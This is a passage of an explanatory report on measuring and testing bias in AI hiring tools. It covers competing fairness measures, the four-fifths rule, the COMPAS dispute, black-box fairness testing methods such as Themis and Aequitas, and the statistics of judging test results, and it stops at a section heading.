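Precision is the share of positive results that are correct. It is equal across groups A and B if P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B), a condition called predictive parity. The idea is that a result should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give a practical reason for this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, which is that if a score means different things in different groups, its reader has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. A recruiter who learned the shortlisting tool's precision figures might doubt everyone it recommended from group B.

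The last measure compares pairs of inputs. Here f(x, g) is the tool's output on a CV x that carries a sign of membership in group g, such as a first name. The output is unchanged by group membership if f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every x. This measure reflects the idea that a protected characteristic should not affect the decision, and it is the closest to the EU's ban on direct discrimination. It does not detect the use of stand-ins for group membership, so a tool that deducts points for career gaps would pass.

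The table of results can't show whether the tool meets this last condition. The tool might add two points to every CV with a name typical of group A and still have equal error rates, if some other feature of the CVs happened to favour group B.

Researchers have proposed many more measures. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, calculated 30 of them on seven datasets and found that they often gave markedly different results on whether a model was fair. Many were near-duplicates, and the 26 that assess a model's decisions fell into seven clusters. The researchers recommend deciding which type of fairness is wanted, then testing one measure from each relevant cluster.

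### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 four American federal agencies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The shortlisting tool's ratio is 31/45, or 0.69. To reach 0.8, it would have to shortlist 36% of group B, or 50 more people.

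Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that many developers of fairness methods treat this ratio as a measure of whether a tool complies with discrimination law. It was meant for a narrower purpose. A low ratio can start an inquiry, but an employer may still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court case behind this area of law, concerned a company that required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the work. A low ratio can help find barriers like these.

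A ratio alone can also mislead. If a tool shortlists 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the guideline, yet the tool rejects people in the second group five times as often. If it shortlists 2% and 1%, the ratio is 0.5, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. Reports of a gap should therefore give both rates.

The guideline may not survive in its present form. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for liability based on unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The opinion does not change the statute or end claims by private parties or under state law, as National Law Review explained in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate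 the Constitution* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reported that, under the EEOC's timetable, one part of the rescission would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

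A provider can keep using 0.8 as a benchmark whatever happens to the guidelines, but it should justify the number on its merits.

### Why the measures conflict

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates whenever the groups' base rates differ. A base rate, p, is the share of a group that is qualified, here 50% and 30%. Writing TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap between their selection rates is

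(p for group A − p for group B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14,

which is the 14 points between 45% and 31%. The gap grows as the tool gets better. A perfect tool has a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 0.60, so it does worse against the four-fifths guideline than the imperfect one.

Equalising selection rates can also conflict with keeping the output unchanged when only the applicant's group changes. Suppose the employer lowers the threshold from 60 to 57 for group B only, so that more of its members pass. If two identical CVs score 58, the one from group B now passes and the other fails. The Office of Legal Counsel discusses a similar dilemma at the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters outperformed others in a promotion exam, and the department refused to use the results because it feared a claim over the disparity. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this refusal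 was unlawful discrimination, because the department had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

That case is an argument against correcting a ratio by sorting people by race. It is a weaker argument against looking at the ratio, finding a requirement that doesn't predict good work, and dropping that requirement for everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel would object to some of these changes too, because it regards even a neutral change as discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance.

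The best-known conflict is between equal precision and equal error rates. It follows from counting the people on a shortlist. In a group of N people, the tool correctly shortlists N × p × TPR of them and wrongly shortlists N × (1 − p) × FPR. Precision, which statisticians call the positive predictive value or PPV, is the correct ones as a share of the total. The wrong ones divided by the correct ones must therefore equal (1 − PPV)/PPV:

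(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

She writes the last term as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, every term on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates have to differ when their base rates differ.

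The ratio p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. Suppose the provider raises precision in group B to group A's 89% and still finds 80% of the qualified people. By the identity, group B's false positive rate must fall to 4.3%, so the tool can shortlist only 30 of the 700 unqualified people instead of 70. An unqualified person in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get an interview as an unqualified person in group B. The provider also could not keep the false positive rate at 10% and raise precision by finding more qualified people. With 70 unqualified people on the shortlist, it would need 560 qualified people to reach 89% precision, and group B has only 300.

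The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never shortlists an unqualified person, because (1 − PPV) is then zero and so is the false positive rate in both groups. Such a tool might shortlist 400 people from group A and 240 from group B, all qualified, and so have equal precision and equal error rates while still rejecting a fifth of the qualified applicants in each group. But a rejected person would be more likely to be qualified in group A (17%) than in group B (8%).

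Kleinberg and colleagues rule out that second exception by setting stricter conditions. They studied scores that state a probability, and set three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. For example, of the people in each group who are given a 70% chance of being qualified, 70% should be qualified. The other two are that qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people, because people who turn out alike should be treated alike. They proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly.

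The core of the proof uses average scores. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, and suppose both are the same in groups A and B. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This gives x = 1 − y for group A and x = 3/7 × (1 − y) for group B. Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every qualified person must score 100% and every unqualified person zero.

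The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so an employer can't avoid it by going back to human recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

That version allows the measures to be met together, within a small tolerance, when the groups' base rates are close. Suppose 480 people in group B were qualified instead of 300. With the same error rates, the tool would shortlist 384 of them and 52 unqualified people. The selection rates would be 45% and 43.6%, and precision would be 88.9% and 88.1%. An employer that accepted differences of up to two percentage points could satisfy all the measures at once. The conflict grows with the difference in base rates, so an employer should estimate that difference before assuming that it has to choose between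 measures.

### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems came out of an argument about American criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida, where officials consulted it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial. Reporters matched the scores with court and jail records for the following two years. The following table is based on figures in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts every score above 4 as "higher risk".

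| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: did not reoffend, but rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: reoffended, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: rated higher risk, and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, relied on the last row, where a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups and slightly more often correct for Black defendants. Northpointe could also cite its own earlier study, in which the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly by risk 69% of the time for white people and 67% for Black people. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its present name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial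 bias. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were well calibrated.

Both sides had calculated correctly, and the identity explains most of their disagreement. Across all defendants, precision was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If both figures had been the same for each group, the different base rates would still have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A stricter definition of high risk doesn't remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

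A gap in error rates can do harm even when it is unavoidable. Chouldechova calculated that if a higher-risk rating brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups of non-reoffenders is that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If the penalty were 100 days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 45 extra days, compared with 23 for white defendants who would not have reoffended. A judge reading a score will naturally care about precision, but it is little comfort to a defendant who would not have reoffended that the rating is reliable on average because other people were rightly detained. ProPublica's measure therefore seems better for a tool that can deprive people of their liberty, but an official who equalised the error rates by setting a different threshold for each race would treat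 defendants who differ only in race differently.

The data had problems too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that reporters made a mistake in assembling the dataset, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes precision substantially but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more serious problem is that these records count people as having reoffended if the police arrested them again. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, which also distorts every figure that depends on knowing who reoffended.

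### A claim that someone can check

The claim that a tool is "free of bias" is true or false only once the provider names a measure, the groups and a tolerance. For the tool that shortlists 45% of group A and 31% of group B, the answer varies with these choices as follows.

| Claim | Figures | True? |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates differ by at most 5 points | 80% and 80% | Yes |
| False positive rates differ by at most 5 points | 10% and 10% | Yes |
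| Precision differs by at most 5 points | 89% and 77% | No |
| Precision differs by at most 15 points | 89% and 77% | Yes |
| The lower selection rate is at least four-fifths of the higher | 45% and 31% | No |
| Selection rates differ by at most 15 points | 45% and 31% | Yes |

All these answers could change if the provider compared different groups, such as people with and without foreign qualifications.

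A checkable claim has to name the measure, the groups compared and the tolerance. It also has to name the tool's version and settings, and the applicants and kind of job it is used for. For example, the provider might state in its brochure that version 3, with its threshold at 60, finds at least 75% of qualified men and at least 75% of qualified women when used on English CVs for warehouse jobs, and that the two rates differ by no more than five percentage points.

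For unchanged output, the tolerance applies to pairs of CVs. The provider could promise that swapping a man's name for a woman's changes the score by less than one point on average and changes the shortlist in fewer than one pair in 200. The average alone is not enough, because a tool that added ten points to half the women's CVs and took ten from the other half would have an average change of zero.

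Whoever sets a tolerance should convert it into a number of people. Five percentage points on the true positive rate is 15 of the 300 qualified applicants in group B. If a large employer had 30,000 qualified applicants in that group, the same five points would be 1,500 people, and a smaller tolerance would be easier to justify. The tolerance should also depend on the stakes, since a gap that is acceptable when a tool decides who gets an early interview may be unacceptable when it decides who gets any interview. Testers should allow separately for sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the possible CVs.

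The provider must set the tolerance before it sees the results. Otherwise it can find a 12-point gap in precision and then choose a tolerance of 15 points so that the system passes.

### Who should choose the measure

If every claim needs a measure, the provider is badly placed to choose it alone. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever measure makes its system look fair. The provider of the shortlisting tool would pick error rates. If its tool instead had equal precision and unequal error rates, it would pick precision, as Northpointe did, and it would have a respectable moral argument for either choice.

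A dispute over job advertisements shows how this works outside the courts. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation in which the campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. The audience Facebook's algorithm selected was 93% women for preschool teacher ads and 6% women for mechanic ads. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in each ad. France's equalities regulator still found the system discriminatory in October 2025. Napolitano argues that Meta, in defending itself this way, was choosing efficiency as its standard of fairness.

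Requiring providers to name their measure doesn't cause this problem, since a provider that says only "free of bias" has more freedom. Naming the measure at least lets other people object to it, but only if they know what it is. The draft European bias standard would require providers to justify a measure and fix tolerances before testing, yet according to Napolitano, the record would stay between the provider and the authorities. Applicants would have no right to learn in advance which kind of fairness the provider had chosen or what differences it considered acceptable.

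Publishing several measures would weaken the objection further. A provider can report all the measures even though the theorems show that it can't equalise them all. It could publish selection rates, both error rates, precision and the results of tests on paired CVs, and then say which of them it promises to keep within a tolerance. This would make it much harder to hide an awkward figure by choosing a favourable one. Selection rates are easy to report, but error rates and precision require a trustworthy list of who is qualified, so a provider that lacks one should say so instead of leaving those figures out.

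People affected by the mistakes should help choose what to promise. The employer knows what the job requires and has to answer to applicants, so it has a better claim than the provider to decide. But it pays for wasted interviews, so it may care about precision more than the applicants do. Consulting applicants or their representatives would help correct this, and legislators can set limits that neither company may bargain away.

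For a shortlisting tool, there is a good case for making equal true positive rates the main promise, because the most serious harm is to qualified people who never get an interview. In almost every case, the tool should also be required to give the same output when only a name or another bare sign of group membership changes, since these have no bearing on whether the applicant can do the job. If the selection ratio is low, the employer should explain the gap and look for requirements that exclude people without predicting good work. The ratio deserves more weight if the employer has reason to think that its records undervalue group B, because the true positive rate would then cover only the people recorded as qualified.

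## How black-box testing looks for bias

The provider of the shortlisting tool might promise that true positive rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points, or that swapping a man's name for a woman's rarely changes the shortlist. An employer considering the tool has to check such promises by submitting CVs and reading the results.

*Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), distinguishes black-box testing from white-box and grey-box testing. A white-box tester knows a system's internal workings, such as its code and data. They might read the rule that deducts points for a career gap, or look for prejudiced decisions in the training data. A grey-box tester knows only some of the internal workings.

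### What the tester can see

Some black-box testers see only a tool's decisions, while others see its scores. Suppose a CV-screening tool takes three points off every woman's score and shortlists anyone who scores at least 60. If a man's CV scores 70, the same CV with a woman's name scores 67, and the tool shortlists both. A tester who sees scores will notice the deduction in every such pair, but one who sees only decisions will notice it only when the man's version scores between 60 and 62.

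A tester who sees only decisions can recover part of this information by submitting many CVs. For example, the tester could remove one year of experience at a time until the tool rejects the CV. If the man's version passes with four years and the woman's version needs five, the tool treats them differently by roughly the value of a year's experience. The provider may charge for each submission or limit their number.

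When a tool gives varying answers to the same input, as language models often do, the tester should submit each version several times and compare the averages. If the same CV scores 61, 64 and 59 on three runs, a three-point gap between a single run of the man's version and a single run of the woman's could easily be chance.

Researchers use the label "black-box" loosely. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) presents a method for testing black-box models, but the method needs the probability behind each prediction, so an employer that sees only shortlists could not use it. Before buying testing software, an employer should check which outputs and data it needs.

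### From a promise to a result

According to Chen and colleagues, testers start by stating the fairness condition. The employer might require the tool to find at least 75% of the qualified people in each group, with a difference of no more than five percentage points between groups. The employer then has to choose the groups. Men and women are an obvious choice, but a tool can fail badly for a group that nobody thought to test, so the employer may also want to compare people with and without foreign qualifications, or look separately at older women.

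Next, the tester needs CVs, which can come from past applicants or be invented. Invented CVs are less realistic, but the tester can control every detail. Before seeing any results, the tester must also set the test oracle, the rule for deciding whether a result is a pass or a failure.

The tester then runs the CVs through the tool, using the version, threshold and job description that the employer intends to use. The report should give the figures for each group and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should also list the individual failures, which help the provider find the fault. If the provider changes the tool, the tester has to run everything again, because a fix for one group can harm another.

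### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers of ordinary software usually know the right answer. If a payroll program should pay €20 an hour, any result other than €800 for 40 hours is a fault. Nobody can establish in the same way that a hiring program should give an applicant 62 points rather than 65, and often nobody knows whether the applicant could do the job.

Testers may not know the right score for a CV, but they can check whether two versions with different names receive the same score, as they should. Software engineers call this kind of expected relation between outputs a metamorphic relation. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou built a program called Themis around this idea and described it in *Fairness Testing* (2017). They point out that comparing the two outputs serves as the oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes, so a computer can run thousands of tests without anyone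 having to judge an applicant.

Checking a relation between two outputs gives the tester less information than comparing an output with a known right answer. If the man's version scores 64 and the woman's 61, the tester knows that the tool treats them differently, but not which score is wrong. A tool that rejects everybody satisfies the relation every time. Someone also has to decide beforehand that the characteristic should make no difference. If a tester applied the same rule to a medical model that correctly uses different haemoglobin limits for men and women, the test would report correct diagnoses as failures.

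Chen and colleagues add that fairness makes the oracle harder to choose, because testers must consider outputs for several groups together and because different definitions of fairness need different oracles. For some of these oracles, such as one for true positive rates, testers must know who is qualified.

One solution is to write some CVs that clearly match a job and some that clearly don't. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, do this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* by instructing a language model to write both kinds. But these CVs leave out borderline applicants, about whom a screening tool is more likely to be wrong.

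### Comparing groups and comparing pairs

In a group comparison, the tester submits CVs from many people in each group and compares the selection rates, errors or scores. The employer might use the CVs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for similar jobs last year. The results reflect everything that differs between the groups, including stand-ins for sex such as career gaps.

In a paired test, the tester copies a CV, changes only a sign of group membership such as the first name, and submits both versions, then repeats this with many other CVs. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in their results must come from the change. Comparing the results of male and female applicants cannot establish this, since the two groups may differ in many other ways. As Yashwant and colleagues explain, researchers have long used paired tests on human employers, sending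 out matching applications under different names and counting the replies.

A tool can pass a paired test even if it selects men and women at very different rates. Suppose one version of the tool rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and shortlists 40% of the rest. If 50 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women have such a gap, the tool shortlists 380 men and 280 women, or 38% and 28%. The ratio is 0.74, below the four-fifths guideline. The tool still passes the paired test, because changing the name on a CV doesn't change the career gap and so never changes the decision.

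The reverse happens when a tool favours men in some cases and women in others, for example men for driving forklifts and women for packing boxes. Suppose the tester submits each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's name. Let u be the share of CVs that the tool shortlists only with the man's name, and v the share it shortlists only with the woman's name. The name then changes the decision for a share u + v of the CVs, while the gap between the two selection rates is u − v. If u and v are both 6%, the name changes the decision for 12% of the CVs, but the selection rates are equal.

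Galhotra and colleagues found something similar when they tested 20 versions of software that predicted people's income or credit, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no conditions, and it was designed not to discriminate by sex. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points. But when Themis changed only the sex of the people it had generated, the prediction changed for 11.27% of them. If both figures described the same inputs, about 5.9% of these people would have done better as one sex and 5.4% as the other.

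They also proved that, across all possible inputs, the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of decisions that change. For two groups, this follows because u − v is never larger than u + v. The proof requires every man to have a counterpart among the women with the same CV. Actual applicants don't come in matched pairs, so the gap among them can be larger than the share of changed decisions, as in the career-gap example, where the gap was ten points and no decisions changed.

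The employer should therefore use both designs. If the group comparison shows a gap but changing names has no effect, the employer can look for the cause using pairs that differ in other parts of the CV. In the example, removing the career gap from the CVs of rejected women would get many of them onto the shortlist. The employer would then know which requirement to question, but not why the provider's model contains it. If changing names does affect decisions, the report should give u and v separately, because a single figure for changed decisions doesn't show which group loses.

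### Generating test cases

No tester can try every input. A form with ten fields and ten possible answers in each allows ten billion combinations, and a CV allows far more because it is free text. Hauer, in *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, considers exhaustive testing infeasible even for common tasks. Researchers have therefore written programs that select which inputs to test.

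Themis creates test profiles of people by choosing a random value for each field from those the user permits, such as certain ages and occupations. It runs the system on each profile and on copies that differ only in, say, sex. A profile counts as a failure if any copy gets a different decision. Themis keeps testing new profiles until the margin of error on the share of failures is as small as the user wants.

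Themis can also vary several characteristics together. For the decision tree with the 11.27% failure rate, the rate rose to 77.2% when Themis could vary sex, race and marital status. Adding a characteristic can never lower the share of failures, because a person whose result changes with sex alone still counts as a failure when Themis varies both sex and race. So once the failure rate for sex alone exceeds the user's limit, Themis can skip every combination that includes sex. In the experiments, this shortcut reduced the number of paired tests by a factor of 148 on average.

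Random choice is inefficient if failures are rare and close together. The shortlisting tool might treat men and women differently only if they are over 50 and have foreign qualifications. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, therefore search near each failure they discover. Their program, Aequitas, relies on the tendency of models to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which makes the neighbours of one failure likely to be failures too. In simplified form, it works like this:

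```
function FAILS(person):
    run the system on a copy of the person for each group
    return TRUE if any two outputs differ by more than the tolerance

# Stage 1: search everywhere
failures = empty list
repeat N times:
    person = random value for every field
    if FAILS(person): add person to failures

# Stage 2: search near each failure
for each start in failures:
    person = copy of start
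    repeat M times:
        pick a field other than group membership
        pick a direction, +1 or -1
        change that field by one step in that direction
        if FAILS(person):
            save a copy of person as a new failure
            make this field and this direction more likely
        else:
            make this direction less likely for this field
```

One step might be an extra year of experience. If adding years keeps producing failures, Aequitas adds years more often.

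Udeshi and colleagues tried this on six models that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one model designed to be fair, 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were failures, compared with about 3.5% of random inputs. Aequitas was looking for failures, so the 70% doesn't measure how often the model discriminates. By random sampling, they estimated that 3.9% of all possible inputs to this model were failures. Directed search is a good way to find examples for a provider to fix, but a tester who wants to know how many applicants a bias affects needs a realistic sample of applicants.

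*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) adapted symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. The technique runs a program on one input and records the conditions the input met, such as "age over 40" and "savings under €5,000". It then reverses one condition and calculates an input that fits the new set. This reaches parts of the program that random inputs might miss.

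A black-box tester can't see the conditions a model uses to make decisions, so Agarwal and colleagues estimate them. They make small changes to an input, observe the outputs and fit a simple decision tree that imitates the model for similar inputs. They then reverse conditions in the tree to generate new test inputs. In 12 comparisons with Themis, an average of 30.3% of their test cases revealed discrimination, against 6.4% for Themis. The method did worse in one comparison, on fraud data, where it found no failures and Themis found three.

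Agarwal and colleagues' method normally starts from the model's training data, which an outside tester doesn't have. When they started from random inputs instead, it found about 310 failures per 1,000 tests on one credit dataset, down from about 420. This was still much more efficient than Themis, which found 44 failures in 598 tests on the same data, or about 74 per 1,000.

### CVs written by language models

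These programs work on tables of facts, where a neighbouring input is easy to define. Text is harder because there is no obvious way to change a sentence by one step. Chen and colleagues describe many studies that use templates, which are short sentences with a blank for a name or a group. Templates are easy to control, but a whole CV contains far more signs of who someone is than a short sentence does.

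Yashwant and colleagues have language models write whole CVs. A model first writes a CV without a name, age, nationality or other personal details. It then rewrites that CV in several versions, each of which should keep the same skills and experience but suggest a different kind of person. The team's example uses 100 basic CVs for five jobs, with nine further versions of each.

Besides swapping names on applications, testers deliberately include unqualified applicants. If they used only qualified ones, they could detect that a tool wrongly rejected people from one group, but not that it also shortlisted unqualified people from another.

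The rewritten CVs in the example have a serious weakness, because each of the nine changes two to four features of the candidate at once. The original candidate is a young man who lives near the workplace and speaks only French. One version turns him into an older woman who lives far away and also speaks English. If the score changes, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is sex, age, distance or language, and English may be a useful skill for the job. Yashwant and colleagues say that testers can vary the features separately, and anyone testing for sex bias should do so.

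A language model may also alter the qualifications by accident. Yashwant and colleagues propose to check for this by comparing the job-match scores of the original and rewritten CVs, but those scores come from the system they are testing. A lower score could mean that the rewriting weakened the CV or that the system is biased. A safer check would be to compare the texts directly and confirm that only the permitted words differ.

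Their rankings can miss bias in another way, because they rank each version of a CV only against other CVs of the same version. If a system took five points off every CV in one version, the ranks in that version would not change. The deduction would show up only in the scores, which they also compare.

If the tool under test also uses a language model, the tester should write the CVs with a model from a different family. Yashwant and colleagues recommend this because a model may prefer text in its own style, and a tester could mistake that for a preference between groups.

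### Whether the test cases are realistic

Changing a single word can change more than one thing about a person, because a first name may suggest class, age or religion as well as sex or ethnic origin. To a British reader, Hugo and Kayleigh probably differ in class as well as sex, so a lower score for Kayleigh would not show which of the two mattered. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and matching them for class and age as closely as possible. They can also swap names within a group. If replacing Hugo with Wayne changes the score as much as replacing Hugo with Kayleigh, something other than sex is probably affecting the score.

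Galhotra and colleagues warn that characteristics such as age and education are correlated, so changing one without the other may create an unrealistic input. If a tester changes only the age on an experienced manager's CV, the result may be a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience. A low score for this applicant might reflect that implausible combination more than bias against young people.

Testers can avoid such contradictions by changing related facts too. Chen and colleagues distinguish causal fairness, which requires the same output when only the protected characteristic changes, from counterfactual fairness, which also accounts for the features that characteristic influences. Under the counterfactual approach, a tester who gives a man's name to the captain of a women's rugby team would also change the team. A year of maternity leave is harder to adjust. Few fathers take a year of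 paternity leave, and deleting the leave would remove a career gap that the tool may be penalising. The tester has to judge how the applicant's life would have differed, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

If a tool consistently scores an implausible CV lower when it carries a woman's name, the tool is using the name, and the provider should find out why, even if nobody would ever submit such a CV. Galhotra and colleagues argue that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. But the tester can't infer from implausible CVs how many applicants will lose an interview.

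Some testing programs are designed to keep their inputs plausible. Chen and colleagues describe one that discards sentences that don't read naturally and another that uses a generative model to keep inputs close to the original data. These methods help avoid obvious nonsense, but an employer should still have someone who knows the job read a sample of the test CVs.

### How practitioners test

Little of this research seems to reach the people who build AI systems. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews from the summer of 2024 with 22 people at a large South American software company, including data scientists, designers and testers. They worked on four AI projects, including a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system, but none was a hiring tool.

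The interviewees mostly improvised. They tried inputs, looked at the results, adjusted the model and tried again. Some edited images or generated artificial ones to represent people missing from their data. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from professional testers. Several relied on overall measures such as accuracy, though one pointed out that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

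The people interviewed at one company often lacked data on underrepresented groups, and deadlines left them little time to investigate. They also complained of unsuitable tools and measures, gaps in their teams' knowledge, and models whose behaviour they could neither explain nor predict. These interviews cannot show how common the problems are elsewhere, but other research supports the complaint about tools. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, report that many fairness-testing tools have broken dependencies (other software they need to run), come with little documentation and require expert knowledge of machine learning. Instead, they built a chat assistant that reviews test plans. When they gave it a plan for a sign-language translator, it flagged the absence of older signers.

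Researchers have also focused on a narrower problem than the one employers face. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of programs that search for biased decisions, and only two dealt with differences between groups. Most of the others judged a program by how many failures it found and how quickly. An employer choosing a hiring tool has more use for an estimate of how many of its own applicants the tool would treat unfairly.

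The employer can run a basic version of either design without special software. For a paired test, it can swap the names on a few hundred CVs, submit both versions and compare the scores in a spreadsheet. For a group comparison, it needs CVs from past applicants whose groups it knows, but it may never have recorded those groups.

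## How much a test result proves

An employer that has tested the shortlisting tool has a set of figures, and must decide whether they are close enough to what the provider promised. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, build this decision into a definition of trustworthiness. On their account, a process is trustworthy if the frequency of an output over n runs is close enough to the probability that the output is supposed to have:

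|a − f| ≤ ε(n).

Here a is the intended probability, f is the observed frequency, and ε(n) is the largest difference allowed between them, which depends on the number of runs. The rule is part of a logical calculus, so each step from the individual runs to the verdict can be checked. Applying the rule requires no knowledge of how the process works, so it suits black-box testing.

One of their examples is a die that may be loaded. Ten throws produce five fives, which is too many for a fair die, so they distrust it. Twenty more throws produce only three fives, for a total of eight in thirty, and they now trust it. The verdict depends on the evidence so far and can change in either direction.

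In their examples, D'Asaro and colleagues set the permitted distance with a 95% confidence interval, the range of probabilities reasonably compatible with the sample. The process passes if the intended probability lies inside that range.

### A closed-source CV tool

D'Asaro and colleagues also apply the rule to a commercial CV-shortlisting program whose code nobody outside the company can see. They check whether the share of women on its shortlists matches their share of the Italian population, about 51%. The following table applies the exact 95% interval to shortlists of four sizes. The last column is for a tool that picks a woman only 30% of the time.

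| People on the shortlist | Numbers of women that pass | Chance that the 30% tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 to 8 | 85% |
| 30 | 10 to 21 | 41% |
| 100 | 41 to 61 | 1% |

(D'Asaro and colleagues give nine women as the upper limit for a shortlist of ten. But the exact interval for nine out of ten starts at 55%, so nine should fail.)

The rule rarely fails a fair tool. With a shortlist of ten, a tool that picks women 51% of the time fails only about 2% of the time. But with so few people, the rule also misses most unfair tools, and with a shortlist of five, no tool can fail, even one that picks five men. The rule therefore gives providers who want their tools to count as trustworthy an incentive to test as little as possible. D'Asaro and colleagues prove that the observed frequency approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows, so the definition works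 well in the long run, but ten results are far too few for a buyer to rely on this.

The general population is also a doubtful reference. If 25% of the applicants for a warehouse job are women, a tool that ignores sex will produce shortlists that are about 25% women, and will fail the test once the sample is large enough. Passing a tool that favours one sex is a worse mistake. Suppose 80 women and 20 men apply for a nursing job, and the tool shortlists ten of each. The tool passes because half the shortlist is female, although it selected 50% of the men and 12.5% of the women.

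A better reference for hiring is the share of women among the qualified applicants. If a tool shortlists qualified men and women at the same rate, and shortlists nobody else, its shortlist will have the same share of women. The calculus allows this reference because the tester supplies the intended probability. D'Asaro and colleagues show that a result of three women out of ten fails against a population that is 70% female. The same result passes against a reference of 51%. A report of such a test should therefore state the reference and the reason for choosing it.

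### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Testers compare two groups with each other more often than they compare one group with a fixed share. The usual significance test assumes that the tool selects both groups at the same rate. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. By convention, a gap is significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

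Suppose a tool shortlists 45 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The p-value is about 0.15, so the provider can truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3.5 points in favour of women to 23.5 points in favour of men. If the tool's true rates were 45% and 35%, a test of this size would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, an article about statistics in the life and natural sciences, explains that a non-significant result is a lack of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) writes that a p-value can only be evidence against the assumption of no difference, never for it. The rule for trusting the CV program has the same weakness, because it treats a failure to rule out the intended probability as a reason for trust.

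Conversely, a statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. If a tool shortlists 40.5% of 100,000 men and 40.0% of 100,000 women, the gap is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but at half a percentage point it may be well within the tolerance.

### Making the provider show that the gap is small

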